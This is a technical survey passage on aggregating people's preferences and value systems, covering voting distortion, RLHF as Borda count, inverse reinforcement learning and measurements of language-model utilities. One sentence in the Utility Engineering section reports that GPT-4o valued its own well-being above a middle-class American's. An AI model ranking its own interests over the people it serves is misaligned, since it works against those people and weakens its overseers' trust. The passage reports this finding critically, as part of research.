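The m² in the first row comes from *plurality*, the rule that elects the option with the most first places. Its winner is the favourite of at least n/m of the n agents. Each of these agents values it at 1/m or more, because a favourite is worth at least the average. The winner's total is therefore at least n/m², and no option's total can exceed n. Anshelevich and colleagues report that no rule with a single winner improves on this by more than a constant factor.

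Borda does much worse, with unbounded distortion. Suppose half the agents rank four options a, b, c, d and the other half rank them d, b, c, a. Borda elects b, everyone's second choice. If all the agents value their favourite at 1 and everything else at 0, b's total utility is zero. This is an odd way to rate a compromise candidate, and it shows how much a worst-case measure depends on extreme utilities.

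In the third row, agents and options are points in a space, and an agent's cost for an option is the distance between them. In 2020, Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah found a rule that achieves a distortion of 3, the best possible for a single winner. As of the 2021 survey, the best possible distortion for lotteries was known only to be between 2 and 3. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026) cites a paper titled *Improving randomized metric distortion to 2.1441*, so the gap seems to have narrowed considerably.

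Value systems probably don't fit this third row. With distances, if one agent is close to both x and y, a second agent close to x can't be far from y. But one driver may like two routes because both are fast, while another likes only the first because it also saves fuel.

A small amount of cardinal information can greatly reduce distortion. Anshelevich and colleagues describe work in which agents rank all the options and are also asked for the numerical values of a few. One such question per agent lowers the single-winner bound from order m² to order m, and on the order of (log m)² questions per agent make the distortion constant.

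All these results assume that adding up different people's utilities is meaningful. Someone who rejects comparisons of utility between people can accept every theorem about distortion and still deny that a high ratio describes a real loss.

### When the comparisons are noisy

The last row of the table comes from *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025), which studies the training of language models on users' comparisons of pairs of responses. It assumes that each user follows their own Bradley-Terry model, in which the difference between two options' utilities is multiplied by a number β. The higher β is, the more reliably people pick the option they value more. At β = 5, someone picks the better option about 62 per cent of the time if the utilities differ by 0.1, and 99 per cent of the time if they differ by 1. Noise is useful here because how often people choose an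 option gives some information about how strongly they prefer it.

It doesn't carry enough if each user makes only one comparison. Gölz and colleagues prove that no rule can then guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

when there are many options, even with unlimited users. This is about 1.08 for β = 1, 2.53 for β = 5 and 5.00 for β = 10.

Their proof uses a population with β = 5 in which 19.9 per cent of users value option a at 1 and all other options at 0. The remaining 80.1 per cent value a at 0 and every other option at 0.1. When a is compared with another option, the minority nearly always picks a, while the majority picks the other option only 62 per cent of the time, and the two effects cancel. Every pair of options splits the users 50–50, so a rule can only guess which option is a. But a has an average utility of about 0.20, 2.5 times that of the others,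 which is about 0.08.

A rule called *maximal lotteries* achieves the best possible bound on distortion. It returns a lottery over options that no other lottery beats more than half the time in head-to-head comparisons. Borda can do worse, but its distortion is at most the square of that bound, or about 6.4 for β = 5, whereas with noiseless rankings its distortion is unbounded.

The result is less discouraging for value systems than it might seem, because researchers usually have many comparisons from each agent. As Gölz and colleagues note, enough repeated comparisons from one person would reveal that person's utilities up to an added constant. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies how many comparisons per user would suffice. However, everyone in the model has the same β. An agent with utilities half as large and a β twice as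 large would make the same choices, so utilities can be compared between people only because the model assumes a common noise level.

Dividing the population can also reduce the loss. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the bound to groups of users, which may overlap, and lets the program use different lotteries for different groups. If nearly all members of a group have the same favourite option, and the program is free to choose it, the group's distortion approaches 1. In a test with human ratings of four coffees and one simulated comparison per respondent, the average distortion in the worst-off group fell from 1.28 to 1.08. This supports describing a society by several value systems, but Brodkey and colleagues specify their groups in advance, whereas a clustering program has to find them.

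### One model fitted to everyone's comparisons

A simpler way to learn a society's preferences is to pool all the comparisons, ignore who made them and fit a single Bradley-Terry model. This is the standard approach in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a language model to produce responses that score well under the fitted model. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the fitted scores rank the options by Borda count, not necessarily by average utility.

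Here the Borda count of an option is its average probability of winning against the other options. Suppose the data are unlimited and cover all pairs equally, and write û(a) for the fitted score of option a, p(a, b) for the share of people who prefer a to b, and σ(x) for 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). At the best fit, each option's predicted wins match its actual wins:

sum over b of σ(û(a) − û(b)) = sum over b of p(a, b).

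The left side increases with û(a). An option that wins more often must therefore have a higher score, so the scores rank the options in the same order as their Borda counts. How strongly anyone prefers an option affects the result only if it changes how often an option wins.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose 80 per cent of users lose 0.1 from seeing the information and 20 per cent gain 1. Showing it raises average utility by 0.12. But if everyone consistently picks what they prefer, users choose the information in only 20 per cent of comparisons, and the model scores it below the alternative.

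Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the fitted order can differ from the order of average utilities even when a majority prefers the option with the higher average in every pair. In one of their simulations, the options are the numbers from 0 to 1. Everyone values an option below 0.8 at its number, but options from 0.8 upwards are worth twice their number to half the population and nothing to the other half. Each option's average utility therefore equals its number, so option 1 is the best. Its Borda count is 0.55, compared with about 0.9 for options just below 0.8, and the fitted scores closely followed the Borda counts.

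Pooling works well when people's deviations from the average utility are independent and have the same distribution for every option. The fitted order then matches the order of average utilities, apart from some unusual distributions. Borda's neglect of extreme utilities isn't always a fault either. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

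Their theorem also allows the program to give each option any score. A program that learns one set of value system weights for a society can only use scores that are weighted sums of the shared alignments. Its ranking may therefore differ from Borda's, but it still fits the same pooled win rates, and its weights needn't be the average of the agents' weights.

### Ranking policies by volume

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) shows how to apply voting to sequential decisions, even though the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. It describes each policy by its *occupancy measure*, a list of how often the policy takes each action in each state. The occupancy measures of all possible policies form a *polytope*, a many-sided solid in high-dimensional space. An agent's expected reward from a policy is the sum of each frequency times the agent's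 reward for that action in that state.

To find how highly an agent ranks a policy, the program measures the volume of the part of the solid that contains the policies the agent likes less and divides it by the total volume. The result is a percentile, so an agent prefers a policy at 0.9 to 90 per cent of the policies available. The Borda score of a policy is the sum of its percentiles over all the agents.

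Rescaling an agent's rewards doesn't change the result. Multiplying the rewards by ten and adding a constant changes the expected reward of every policy but leaves the policies in the same order. The same part of the solid lies below any given policy, so the volume of that part and the policy's percentile stay the same. If the agents' rewards are added up directly, rescaling one agent's rewards can change the result.

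In an example with one state and three roads, an agent's rewards are 1 for the best road, r for the middle one and 0 for the worst, and a policy assigns a probability to each road. The policies form a triangle, and always taking the middle road has a percentile of exactly r. An ordinary Borda count would give the middle road one point whether r was 0.1 or 0.9. The percentile distinguishes these cases because the agent ranks every random mixture of roads, and that ranking determines the relative sizes of its gains.

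So Policy Aggregation dispenses with a common unit, but it still uses the cardinal information about each agent that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues call for.

The drawback, as with range and variance normalisation, is that the result depends on the set of options. If r = 0.5 and somebody builds a second road that is as bad as the worst one, the solid gains a dimension and the percentile of the middle road rises from 0.5 to 0.75, even though the agent feels the same about the original roads.

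Computation is hard for some voting rules and manageable for others:

- **Plurality** selects the policy that is optimal for the most agents. Finding it is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm is fast in every case, and even a good approximation is out of reach unless P = NP.
- **Approval voting**, in which an agent approves policies above a chosen percentile, is NP-hard when the threshold is above 7/8.
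- **Borda** has unknown complexity. Alamdari and colleagues approximate it with standard optimisation software.
- **Max-quantile** makes the lowest percentile of any agent as high as possible. An algorithm can get close to the optimum in polynomial time if it has a subroutine for estimating volumes. There is always a policy that puts every agent at or above 1/e, about the 37th percentile.

Alamdari and colleagues tested the rules on simulated agents who disagreed about which of five warehouses to monitor. The problem had 243 states and six actions. Sampling 500,000 random policies to estimate the percentiles took up to two hours on 20 parallel processes. Each rule then ran in under ten minutes. They say scaling beyond thousands of agents, states and actions will require better algorithms.

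When five agents each cared about a different warehouse, maximising the sum of their rewards nearly ignored one agent. The Gini index, which is 0 when everyone does equally well, was 0.44 for the sum and about 0.02 for both Borda and max-quantile. The researchers had multiplied each agent's penalties by a random factor and then judged the outcomes on normalised rewards. That test is fair if the factors are arbitrary units, but if an agent with a large factor really had more to lose, it was right to favour that agent, as maximising the sum does.

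### Exaggeration and other false reports

Another argument for rankings is that they leave less room for exaggeration. Suppose three neighbours score two options from 0 to 10, and the option with the higher total wins. Two of them give x a 6 and y a 4. The third neighbour's honest scores are 5 for x and 8 for y, so x wins by 17 to 16. If the third neighbour reports 0 and 10 instead, y wins by 18 to 12. With rankings, the third neighbour could only put y above x, without saying by how much, and no voter can gain by lying in a majority vote between two options.

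The protection disappears with a third option. Suppose three of five agents rank the options a, b, c and the other two honestly rank them b, a, c. Borda elects a by 8 points to 7. If the two agents exaggerate their dislike of a by reporting b, c, a, then b wins by 7 to 6. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people who supply comparisons for a pooled model have the same incentive.

Switching to another voting rule doesn't solve the problem. A rule is *strategyproof* if no agent can ever gain by reporting false preferences. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, covers rules that pick a single winner from agents' rankings. It shows that if at least three options can win and agents may have any ranking, the only strategyproof rules are dictatorships, which always elect one particular agent's favourite.

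Agents who report numbers don't always gain by exaggerating, either. Suppose five agents report 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 as the weight society should give to safety. The mean and the median are both 0.5. The agent at 0.6 can pull the mean up to 0.58 by reporting 1, but the median stays at 0.5. The median minimises the sum of absolute differences from the reports, and *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression* (2026) describes a more general result, that fitting a model by minimising absolute differences gives no agent a reason to misreport when each supplies one data point. Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem doesn't apply to the median example because each agent wants the result to be as close as possible to their own number.

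Medians are harder to use with several values. If three agents each put all their weight on a different value, the median weight on every value is zero.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan et al., 2025) studies a setting close to value system learning. Each of k people has a reward function that is a weighted sum of known features, and each compares trajectories according to a Bradley-Terry model. The goal is to find a policy with the highest average reward. The paper shows that a single dishonest person can make an existing method perform almost arbitrarily badly by claiming to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody.

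They also prove that, with k people, any fully strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward in the worst case. The proof turns the learning problem into an election and applies the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. A method that always follows one person does badly when everyone else wants the opposite, and a method that only chooses between two fixed options does badly when both are nearly worthless.

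Their alternative is approximately strategyproof. The program estimates each person's weights separately, with a margin of error, and takes the median for each feature. It then selects the policy that does best under the least favourable weights within the margins. The possible gain from lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per person, if those comparisons cover the features well. The average reward approaches the optimum as the number of people grows, if the number of comparisons per person also grows fast enough.

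These guarantees require policies that can combine any level of one feature with any level of another, so they wouldn't cover the simulated road network from the previous section, where efficiency and sustainability mostly rise and fall together.

Learning from agents' behaviour instead of their reports might make lying harder. Alamdari and colleagues argue that manipulators would then have to act in a way that leads the program to infer a false reward that benefits them. A driver, for example, would have to work out which trips to fake and then drive them. Alamdari and colleagues think this would probably reduce manipulation in practice, but they didn't test it.

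## How can one agent's value system be learned on a cardinal scale?

Adding up agents' scores requires knowing, for each agent, how much better one option is than another. In the 2026 article with the two-route example, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues split learning this information into two stages. First, a program learns a score for each value from experts who compare options on that value alone. Then it infers the weights one agent puts on the values from that agent's behaviour. The first stage gives cardinal scores if its assumptions hold. The second is less reliable because different weights can produce the same behaviour.

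### Learning each value from quantified comparisons

It is hard to learn what a value means from behaviour alone. Suppose an agent who cares only about sustainability can take action a, b or c and always takes a. Any reward function that ranks a above b and c fits this behaviour, so the program can't learn from it whether b is more sustainable than c.

Comparing b and c directly would show which ranks higher but not by how much, and the amount matters when an agent combines several values. For example, if an expert reports only that route e1 is more efficient and route e2 is more sustainable, we can't tell which route a driver with weights (2, 1) prefers.

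Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore ask for a number with each comparison. The data for one value consist of entries (τ, τ′, y), where τ and τ′ are trajectories and y measures how strongly τ beats τ′ on that value. If A(τ) is the true alignment of τ, then

y = exp A(τ) / (exp A(τ) + exp A(τ′)).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with y as a stated strength instead of a probability. Dividing y by 1 − y cancels the denominator and leaves exp A(τ) / exp A(τ′), so

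ln(y / (1 − y)) = A(τ) − A(τ′).

A single accurate y thus gives the exact difference in alignment. For the two routes, an expert on efficiency would report y = 0.574 in favour of e1, and ln(0.574 / 0.426) is 0.3, the true difference. An expert on sustainability would report y = 0.690 in favour of e2, which gives the true difference of 0.8.

The program represents the reward for each value as a neural network. It adds up the network's rewards along each trajectory and turns the totals into a predicted strength p with the same formula. It then adjusts the network to minimise the loss

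L = −(average over the data of y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)).

For each comparison, the loss is lowest when p equals y. With y = 0.574, the loss is 0.682 at p = 0.574, 0.693 at p = 0.5 and 1.04 at p = 0.9. If the expert had reported only the winner, y would be 1, and the loss would keep falling as the program widened the gap between the two scores, so the size of the gap would depend on when training stopped.

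### What the three propositions guarantee

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove three results about the learned scores.

By Proposition 1, the learned alignments equal the true ones plus a constant that is the same for every trajectory in the data. At the minimum of the loss, every p equals its y, so every learned difference equals the true difference. The proof assumes that the network can represent the true reward, that training reaches the minimum, and that a chain of comparisons links all the trajectories. If experts compared city trips only with each other and country trips only with each other, each group could have its own constant, and the program couldn't rank a city trip against a country trip.

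Such constants don't change the order of the routes (**Proposition 2**). Suppose the learned efficiency of every route is 5 too high and the learned sustainability is 3 too low. For the driver with weights (2, 1), this adds 2 × 5 − 3 = 7 to every route's score, so the order stays the same. Multiplying all the alignments by a positive number also preserves the order, but the number must be the same for every value. Otherwise the wrong route can rank first, as it did earlier when only the efficiency figures doubled.

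Proposition 3 extends the guarantee to trajectories outside the data, provided the true reward is a weighted sum of p known features. If fuel is the only feature, two trips that use different amounts are enough. For example, if one trip uses 2 litres, the other uses 5, and the second trip's alignment is 1.2 lower, then each litre lowers alignment by 0.4. In general, p + 1 trajectories suffice if their feature totals vary enough for the equations to have only one solution. The constant from Proposition 1 also disappears, because a weighted sum of features has no constant term. In practice, as the researchers point out, nobody knows in advance whether the reward is linear or which trajectories to compare, so a program will need far more data.

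The propositions require experts to supply a number y that follows the formula exactly, on the same scale for every value. This is hard, especially for long trajectories. A difference of 5 in alignment corresponds to y = 0.993 and a difference of 10 to y = 0.99995, so a person who answers "99 per cent" in both cases understates the larger difference by about half. No person had to supply such numbers in the experiments, because the comparisons came from simulations in which the true alignments were known.

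### Two simulated worlds

The first simulation, Firefighters, concerns a fire in a high-rise building. The simulation has seven actions and 1,200 states, which record such things as the fire's intensity and the firefighter's health. The two values are professionalism, meaning good firefighting practice, and proximity, meaning saving lives regardless of the consequences. Finding out more about a poorly understood building has a reward of 1.0 for professionalism and −0.5 for proximity. Evacuating occupants normally has a reward of 1.0 for proximity, but its reward for professionalism falls as the fire grows more intense.

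Roadworld, the second simulation, is the route-choice task mentioned earlier, with sustainability, comfort and efficiency as its values. Its network has 714 road segments from Shanghai. The simulation computes each segment's fuel use, discomfort and travel time by multiplying the segment's length by fixed rates for its road type.

For each value, the program received 10,000 quantified comparisons in Firefighters and 7,000 in Roadworld. The researchers then drew 1,000 random pairs of trajectories and combined the values with various weights. They checked whether the learned alignments gave each pair the same ranking as the true alignments, counting scores within 0.04 of each other as ties. The rankings matched for 98.7 to 99.5 per cent of pairs in Firefighters, depending on the weights, and for all pairs in Roadworld.

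The perfect result in Roadworld came from an easy test. The network's inputs were the negatives of fuel use, discomfort and travel time, and each value was exactly one of these inputs, so the program only had to match each value to its input. Firefighters is the better test because its rewards follow rules that depend on the situation.

### Finding an agent's weights from its behaviour

The second stage uses *maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning*. Many rewards can explain the same behaviour, and this method deals with the ambiguity by assuming that the agent acts as randomly as its observed behaviour allows. The program repeats four steps:

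1. It combines the learned rewards into one reward, using its current guess at the agent's weights.
2. It works out how a simulated agent with that reward would act. The simulated agent favours actions with a high expected future reward but sometimes takes others.
3. It calculates how often the simulated agent would take each action in each state.
4. It compares these frequencies with those of the real agent and adjusts the weights.

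If μ̂(s, a) is the simulated agent's frequency for action a in state s, μ(s, a) the real agent's, and Rᵢ(s, a) the reward for value i, the adjustment to weight wᵢ is

wᵢ ← wᵢ − η × sum over all s and a of (μ̂(s, a) − μ(s, a)) Rᵢ(s, a),

where η sets the size of the step. The sum is simply the simulated agent's average alignment with value i minus the real agent's. If the real firefighter achieves more professionalism than the simulated one, the weight on professionalism goes up.

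Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested this in Firefighters with six simulated agents, ranging from one that valued only proximity to one that valued only professionalism, and repeated each experiment ten times. Even with the rewards learned in the first stage, the average learned weights were within 0.002 of the true ones. The learned value systems agreed with the originals on at least 99 per cent of random comparisons between trajectories. The weights also affected behaviour. Over an episode of 50 actions, the agent that valued only professionalism scored about 4.9 on professionalism and 2.9 on proximity, while the agent that valued only proximity scored about 4.2 and 3.5.

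Two features of the design helped the learning program, and neither would hold for real firefighters. The researchers computed the frequencies μ from each agent's true policy rather than from a sample of its trajectories, so the program had, in effect, unlimited data. The simulated firefighters also chose actions by the same partly random rule that the program assumes.

### The same routes from different weights

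Roadworld had ten simulated drivers, who always took the best route by their own weights. The program reproduced their routes exactly, apart from ties, in every repetition. But it didn't always recover the weights, as the four drivers who gave sustainability no weight at all illustrate:

| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Learned weights | Agreement on random pairs |
|---|---|---|
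| (0, 0, 1) | (0.012, 0.011, 0.977) | 99.2% |
| (0, 0.33, 0.67) | (0.148, 0.405, 0.447) | 95.0% |
| (0, 0.67, 0.33) | (0.127, 0.695, 0.178) | 98.3% |
| (0, 1, 0) | (0.009, 0.982, 0.009) | 99.8% |
| Average: (0, 0.50, 0.50) | (0.074, 0.523, 0.403) | |

The adjustment rule explains the spurious concern for sustainability mentioned earlier, which belongs to the driver in the second row. Once the simulated driver takes the same routes as the real one, μ̂ equals μ, so the sum is zero and the weights stop changing, even if they are wrong. Because fuel use and travel time are correlated on these roads, the program can shift weight from efficiency to sustainability without changing the simulated driver's routes.

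Drivers with different values can take routes that are almost impossible for a program to tell apart. In the reported results, a driver with weights (0, 0.33, 0.67), who doesn't care about fuel, had average alignments of −6.798, −8.991 and −4.819. A driver who weighted all three values equally had averages of −6.796, −8.993 and −4.819.

The accuracy of an average over agents depends on who is in the society. Across all ten drivers, the learned average of (0.342, 0.346, 0.312) is close to the true average of one third for each value. The errors largely cancel because the program moved weight from efficiency to sustainability for some drivers and in the opposite direction for others. In a society of just the four drivers in the table, the errors can't cancel, because a weight of zero can only be overestimated. The learned average then gives 7 per cent of the weight to a value that nobody holds.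 If every member resembled the driver in the second row, the figure would be 15 per cent. Adding more such drivers wouldn't help, because the learned weights in the table are already averages over ten runs.

Such an error could change a decision. Suppose the four drivers' city can improve either efficiency alone by 1 unit, or efficiency by 0.9 and sustainability by 1. The first plan is better under the true average weights, scoring 0.50 against 0.45, but the second is better under the learned weights, scoring about 0.44 against 0.40. Few pairs of existing routes offer a trade like this, which is why the learned value systems still did well on random pairs. But a society would want an aggregate value system partly for new decisions, and new roads or fuel taxes may well separate values that used to rise and fall together. Asking drivers about invented routes that trade fuel against time would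 provide the missing evidence.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues require a learned value system function only to rank options as the agent does, and they conclude that inverse reinforcement learning seems to recover the agent's *ordinal* preferences adequately. Ordinal preferences are enough to predict one driver's routes, but they aren't enough to average weights over drivers, even if every driver's weights are in the same unit.

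### Ratings, lotteries and prices

Another simple way to find out how strongly someone prefers one option to another is to ask for ratings. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest this when experts can't state y precisely. The program puts the two ratings into the formula in place of the alignments. Ratings of 4 and 2 out of 5 give y = 0.88. If the expert uses a ten-point scale and answers 8 and 4, y rises to 0.98 and the implied gap doubles. The choice of scale does no harm if experts use the same scale in the same way for every value. But if the sustainability expert is cautious and spreads ratings half as widely as the efficiency expert, the program will learn sustainability at half its size, and the learned scores will favour the wrong route for the driver with weights (2, 1). The steps on the scale must also be equal, so that moving from 1 to 2 means as much as moving from 4 to 5.

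Asking an agent to choose between lotteries avoids the need for ratings on a numerical scale. Suppose the driver's scores are −5.4 for e2, −5.6 for e1 and −6.4 for a bad third route. An interviewer offers a choice between e1 for certain and a gamble between e2 and the bad route, and varies the odds until the driver is indifferent. If the driver maximises expected score, this happens at an 80 per cent chance of e2, since 0.8 × (−5.4) + 0.2 × (−6.4) = −5.6. This places e1 four fifths of the way from the worst route to the best, which is cardinal information that a ranking of the three routes would not give. However, a driver who dislikes risk will demand better odds, and the method will then place e1 higher than the weighted sum does.

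Prices are a third option. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) tried using them to train language models. They start from a proof that comparisons between responses can't always identify the model a developer would prefer. Suppose one version of a chatbot corrects a dangerous medical error, while another improves the wording of two other answers. A developer who values the correction at 100 and each improvement at 0.2 should choose the first version. Another developer might care more about wording and prefer the second. But both agree on which response to each question is better, so they supply identical comparisons. Any program that uses only these comparisons will pick the same version for both developers, which will be the wrong choice for one of them.

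The proof depends on what is being compared, as well as on the comparisons being ordinal. If each developer could compare whole chatbots, one comparison would show which of these two versions they preferred. Similarly, in value system learning, comparing routes on efficiency alone doesn't reveal how a driver trades efficiency off against other values, but the driver's choices between whole routes can. Whole chatbots are much harder to compare than routes, however, and Whitfill and Slocum think someone might need weeks to decide between two of them.

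Five people stated how much they would pay to replace one response with another, for more than 25,000 pairs. Stating a price took roughly 6 to 10 per cent longer than making an ordinary comparison. For example, replacing an error message with a full answer about data structures was valued at 6.34, while replacing a chatty definition of the nuclear family with a more formal one was valued at 0.13. The program then fits rewards whose differences are as close as possible to the stated prices.

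In the most direct test, people judged small sets of responses and also chose between two whole models that differed on only three questions. Training on prices selected the preferred model in 90 per cent of 401 cases, against 83 per cent for training on comparisons. When Whitfill and Slocum trained a full language model on the real data, the two methods predicted the preferred response about equally often, 51.6 and 51.1 per cent of the time. With each case weighted by its price, the figures were 56.7 and 52.8 per cent. Training on prices was worse on matters of style. One would expect this pattern from a method that gives more weight to high-stakes cases, but the gains on real data are modest.

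Money is an imperfect unit for comparing how much different people care, because what they would pay depends partly on their wealth. If Carla would pay seven euros to take the highway and Ana would pay one euro to avoid it, adding up the euros favours the highway, but Carla may simply be richer. Whitfill and Slocum assume that each extra dollar is worth the same to a person, and they divide each person's prices by the standard deviation of those prices, a form of the variance normalisation described earlier. This removes most of what the prices might have revealed about whose stakes are higher. That matters little for their purpose, since they are estimating what one developer wants and say explicitly that they aren't aggregating preferences across people. They also collected stated prices, not actual payments, so nobody lost money by exaggerating.

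### Why noise is an ambiguous measure of strength

A program can also try to estimate the strength of a preference from how consistently someone acts on it. If Ana chooses e1 over e2 nine times in ten, and e1 over another route six times in ten, the Bradley-Terry model gives gaps of ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.2 and ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.4. The first preference then appears more than five times as strong as the second.

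That inference is reasonable only if Ana is equally prone to error in both choices. Whitfill and Slocum give a counterexample. Nearly everyone will prefer a text without an obvious spelling mistake to the same text with it, and accurate health information to dangerously wrong advice. Because both choices are close to unanimous, the Bradley-Terry model assigns the two preferences similar strengths. The frequency measures how easy the difference is to see rather than how strong the preference is. The prices Whitfill and Slocum collected also had a more peaked distribution, with thinner tails, than the model implies.

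Comparisons between agents are less reliable, because we can infer only the product of the gap in utility and the agent's consistency, β, from an agent's choices. If Ben chooses e1 over e2 only six times in ten, he may care less than Ana, or he may care just as much but choose less consistently. If we assume that everyone has the same β, we underestimate how much inconsistent agents care and give them less influence on a sum of utilities.

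Maximum-entropy learning has the same weakness, because it also assumes a fixed amount of randomness. If a firefighter with weights (0.2, 0.8) acted twice as consistently as assumed, the best fit would be (0.4, 1.6). Rescaling the weights to sum to one would give the correct ratio between the values, but would remove any information about how strong the firefighter's preferences are compared with anyone else's.

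A similar confusion can arise in the first stage when no expert can state y. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues mention in a footnote that a program might then approximate y by combining yes-or-no judgements from several agents. If y is the share of agents who think e2 uses less fuel than e1, it measures how many agents agree, not how much less fuel e2 uses. Agents with fuel gauges might all agree about a difference of a few millilitres, and the program would then treat that difference as huge.

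| Source | What the agent does | What sets the size of a gap | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Scores each option | Points between the two scores | People use the scale differently |
| Lotteries | Chooses between a certain option and a gamble | Odds at which the agent is indifferent | Attitudes to risk |
| Prices | States a price for switching options | The price | Wealth, and answers that cost nothing |
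| Choice noise | Chooses repeatedly | How often one option wins | Carelessness, and differences that are obvious but unimportant |

### Measuring the utilities of language models

The agents in a society could also be AI systems. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models have preferences consistent enough for a utility function to describe. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of these outcomes by answering only "A" or "B". In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they always presented the options in both orders.

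To turn the choices into numbers, they used a *Thurstonian model*, a relative of Bradley-Terry. Each outcome x has a utility that varies randomly around a mean μ(x) with variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Because each outcome has its own variance, the fit can partly distinguish a small gap from an erratic response. Between two language models it can't. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so each language model's utilities still have an arbitrary unit.

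Larger models had more consistent preferences. For the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. The fitted utilities also predicted larger models' choices more accurately. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

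The most relevant test for a cardinal scale used lotteries. Mazeika and colleagues added options such as a 50 per cent chance of $100 and a 50 per cent chance of nothing, fitted their utilities from the models' choices, and compared the results with the average utility of the possible outcomes. The discrepancy shrank as models grew, so in larger models the scale derived from noise in their choices roughly agrees with the scale derived from risk. The fitting procedure does not force this agreement, which makes it better evidence for a cardinal scale than consistent rankings are.

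The paper also calculates exchange rates, or how many units of one good have the same utility as one unit of another. It does this by fitting the curve U(N) = a ln N + b to the utility of N units of each good, with a and b specific to the good. By this measure, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

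These exchange rates are sensitive to small differences in utility. If two goods have the same slope a, and their intercepts differ by d, the exchange rate is exp(d / a). A utility gap of 0.46 gives an exchange rate of ten to one when a = 0.2, but 1.6 to one when a = 1. So a model whose choices hardly depend on the number of lives will show extreme exchange rates even if its utilities for two countries differ only slightly.

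Forced choices also give an agent no direct way to report indifference. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option came first. It took the money when the offer rose to $10,000 and the car when the offer fell to $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the constant "A" as expressing indifference. Averaging over both orders counts these answers as a 50–50 preference, which made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices. They also found that utilities correlated strongly across languages, phrasings and answer labels for both GPT-4o and its smaller version.

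*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) disputes how much such measurements show. It reports a case study in which a language model was given an explicit option to express indifference, and the high-level findings of Mazeika and colleagues did not replicate. This objection is serious because, if averaging over both orders already captured indifference correctly, adding the option should have made little difference.

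In a separate experiment, Khan and colleagues put 180 questions from international opinion surveys to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the answer options, or had the models reply with the text of an answer instead of its number. These changes often moved the responses by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. The robustness checks in *Utility Engineering* don't rule this out, because they averaged choices between pairs over both orders, whereas this experiment measured the effect of the order itself. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested in both papers, so the numbers may not hold for current systems. Anyone who wants to combine the value systems of AI agents would still need to repeat the measurements in several formats, with ties allowed, before using the utilities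 as inputs.

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to give a language model the preferences of a society. They simulated a citizens' assembly by having another language model play six people for each question, with profiles based on US census data. They then trained a smaller model to choose each outcome with a probability equal to its share of the vote. If five of the six citizens slightly preferred x and the sixth strongly preferred y, the model was still trained to choose x 83 per cent of the time. In a Thurstonian fit to the trained model's choices, the size of the majority would then appear as the strength of a single agent's preference.

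## Which rule should combine the agents, and can the rule be learned?

Suppose a program has learned the weights of the three travellers from earlier, and nobody disputes the scales. Ana and Ben put 0.8 on efficiency, and Carla puts 0.1. Someone still has to decide how to combine the three weights into one. Most researchers pick a rule in advance. The alternative is to infer the rule from examples of collective decisions that somebody considers good.

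### Minimising the distance to everyone

*Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024) looks for the value system that is closest overall to those of the society's members. All agents share the same lists of values and options. Each agent supplies a table of how far each option promotes each value, and its preferences over the values. The program finds a consensus table and consensus preferences separately, using the same formula for both.

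Write Tᵢ[j] for agent i's number for item j, T[j] for the consensus number and cᵢ for the agent's influence. The program chooses T to minimise

Uₚ = (sum over all i and j of cᵢ × |Tᵢ[j] − T[j]|ᵖ)^(1/p).

The parameter p runs from 1 to infinity and sets how much large disagreements count. At p = 1, two disagreements of 0.1 are as bad as one of 0.2. As p grows, larger disagreements matter more, and at p = ∞ only the largest disagreement in the society matters.

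For the three travellers, with equal influence, the formula gives:

| p | Consensus weight on efficiency | Sum of the three distances | Largest distance | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 (the median) | 0.70 | 0.70 | e1 |
| 2 | 0.567 (the mean) | 0.93 | 0.47 | e2 |
| 3 | 0.510 | 0.99 | 0.41 | e2 |
| ∞ | 0.45 (midway between the extremes) | 1.05 | 0.35 | e2 |

The short route e1 is chosen only if the weight on efficiency is above 8/11, or about 0.727. So p = 1 and p = 2 lead to different routes for the same three people, and the choice switches at a p of about 1.32.

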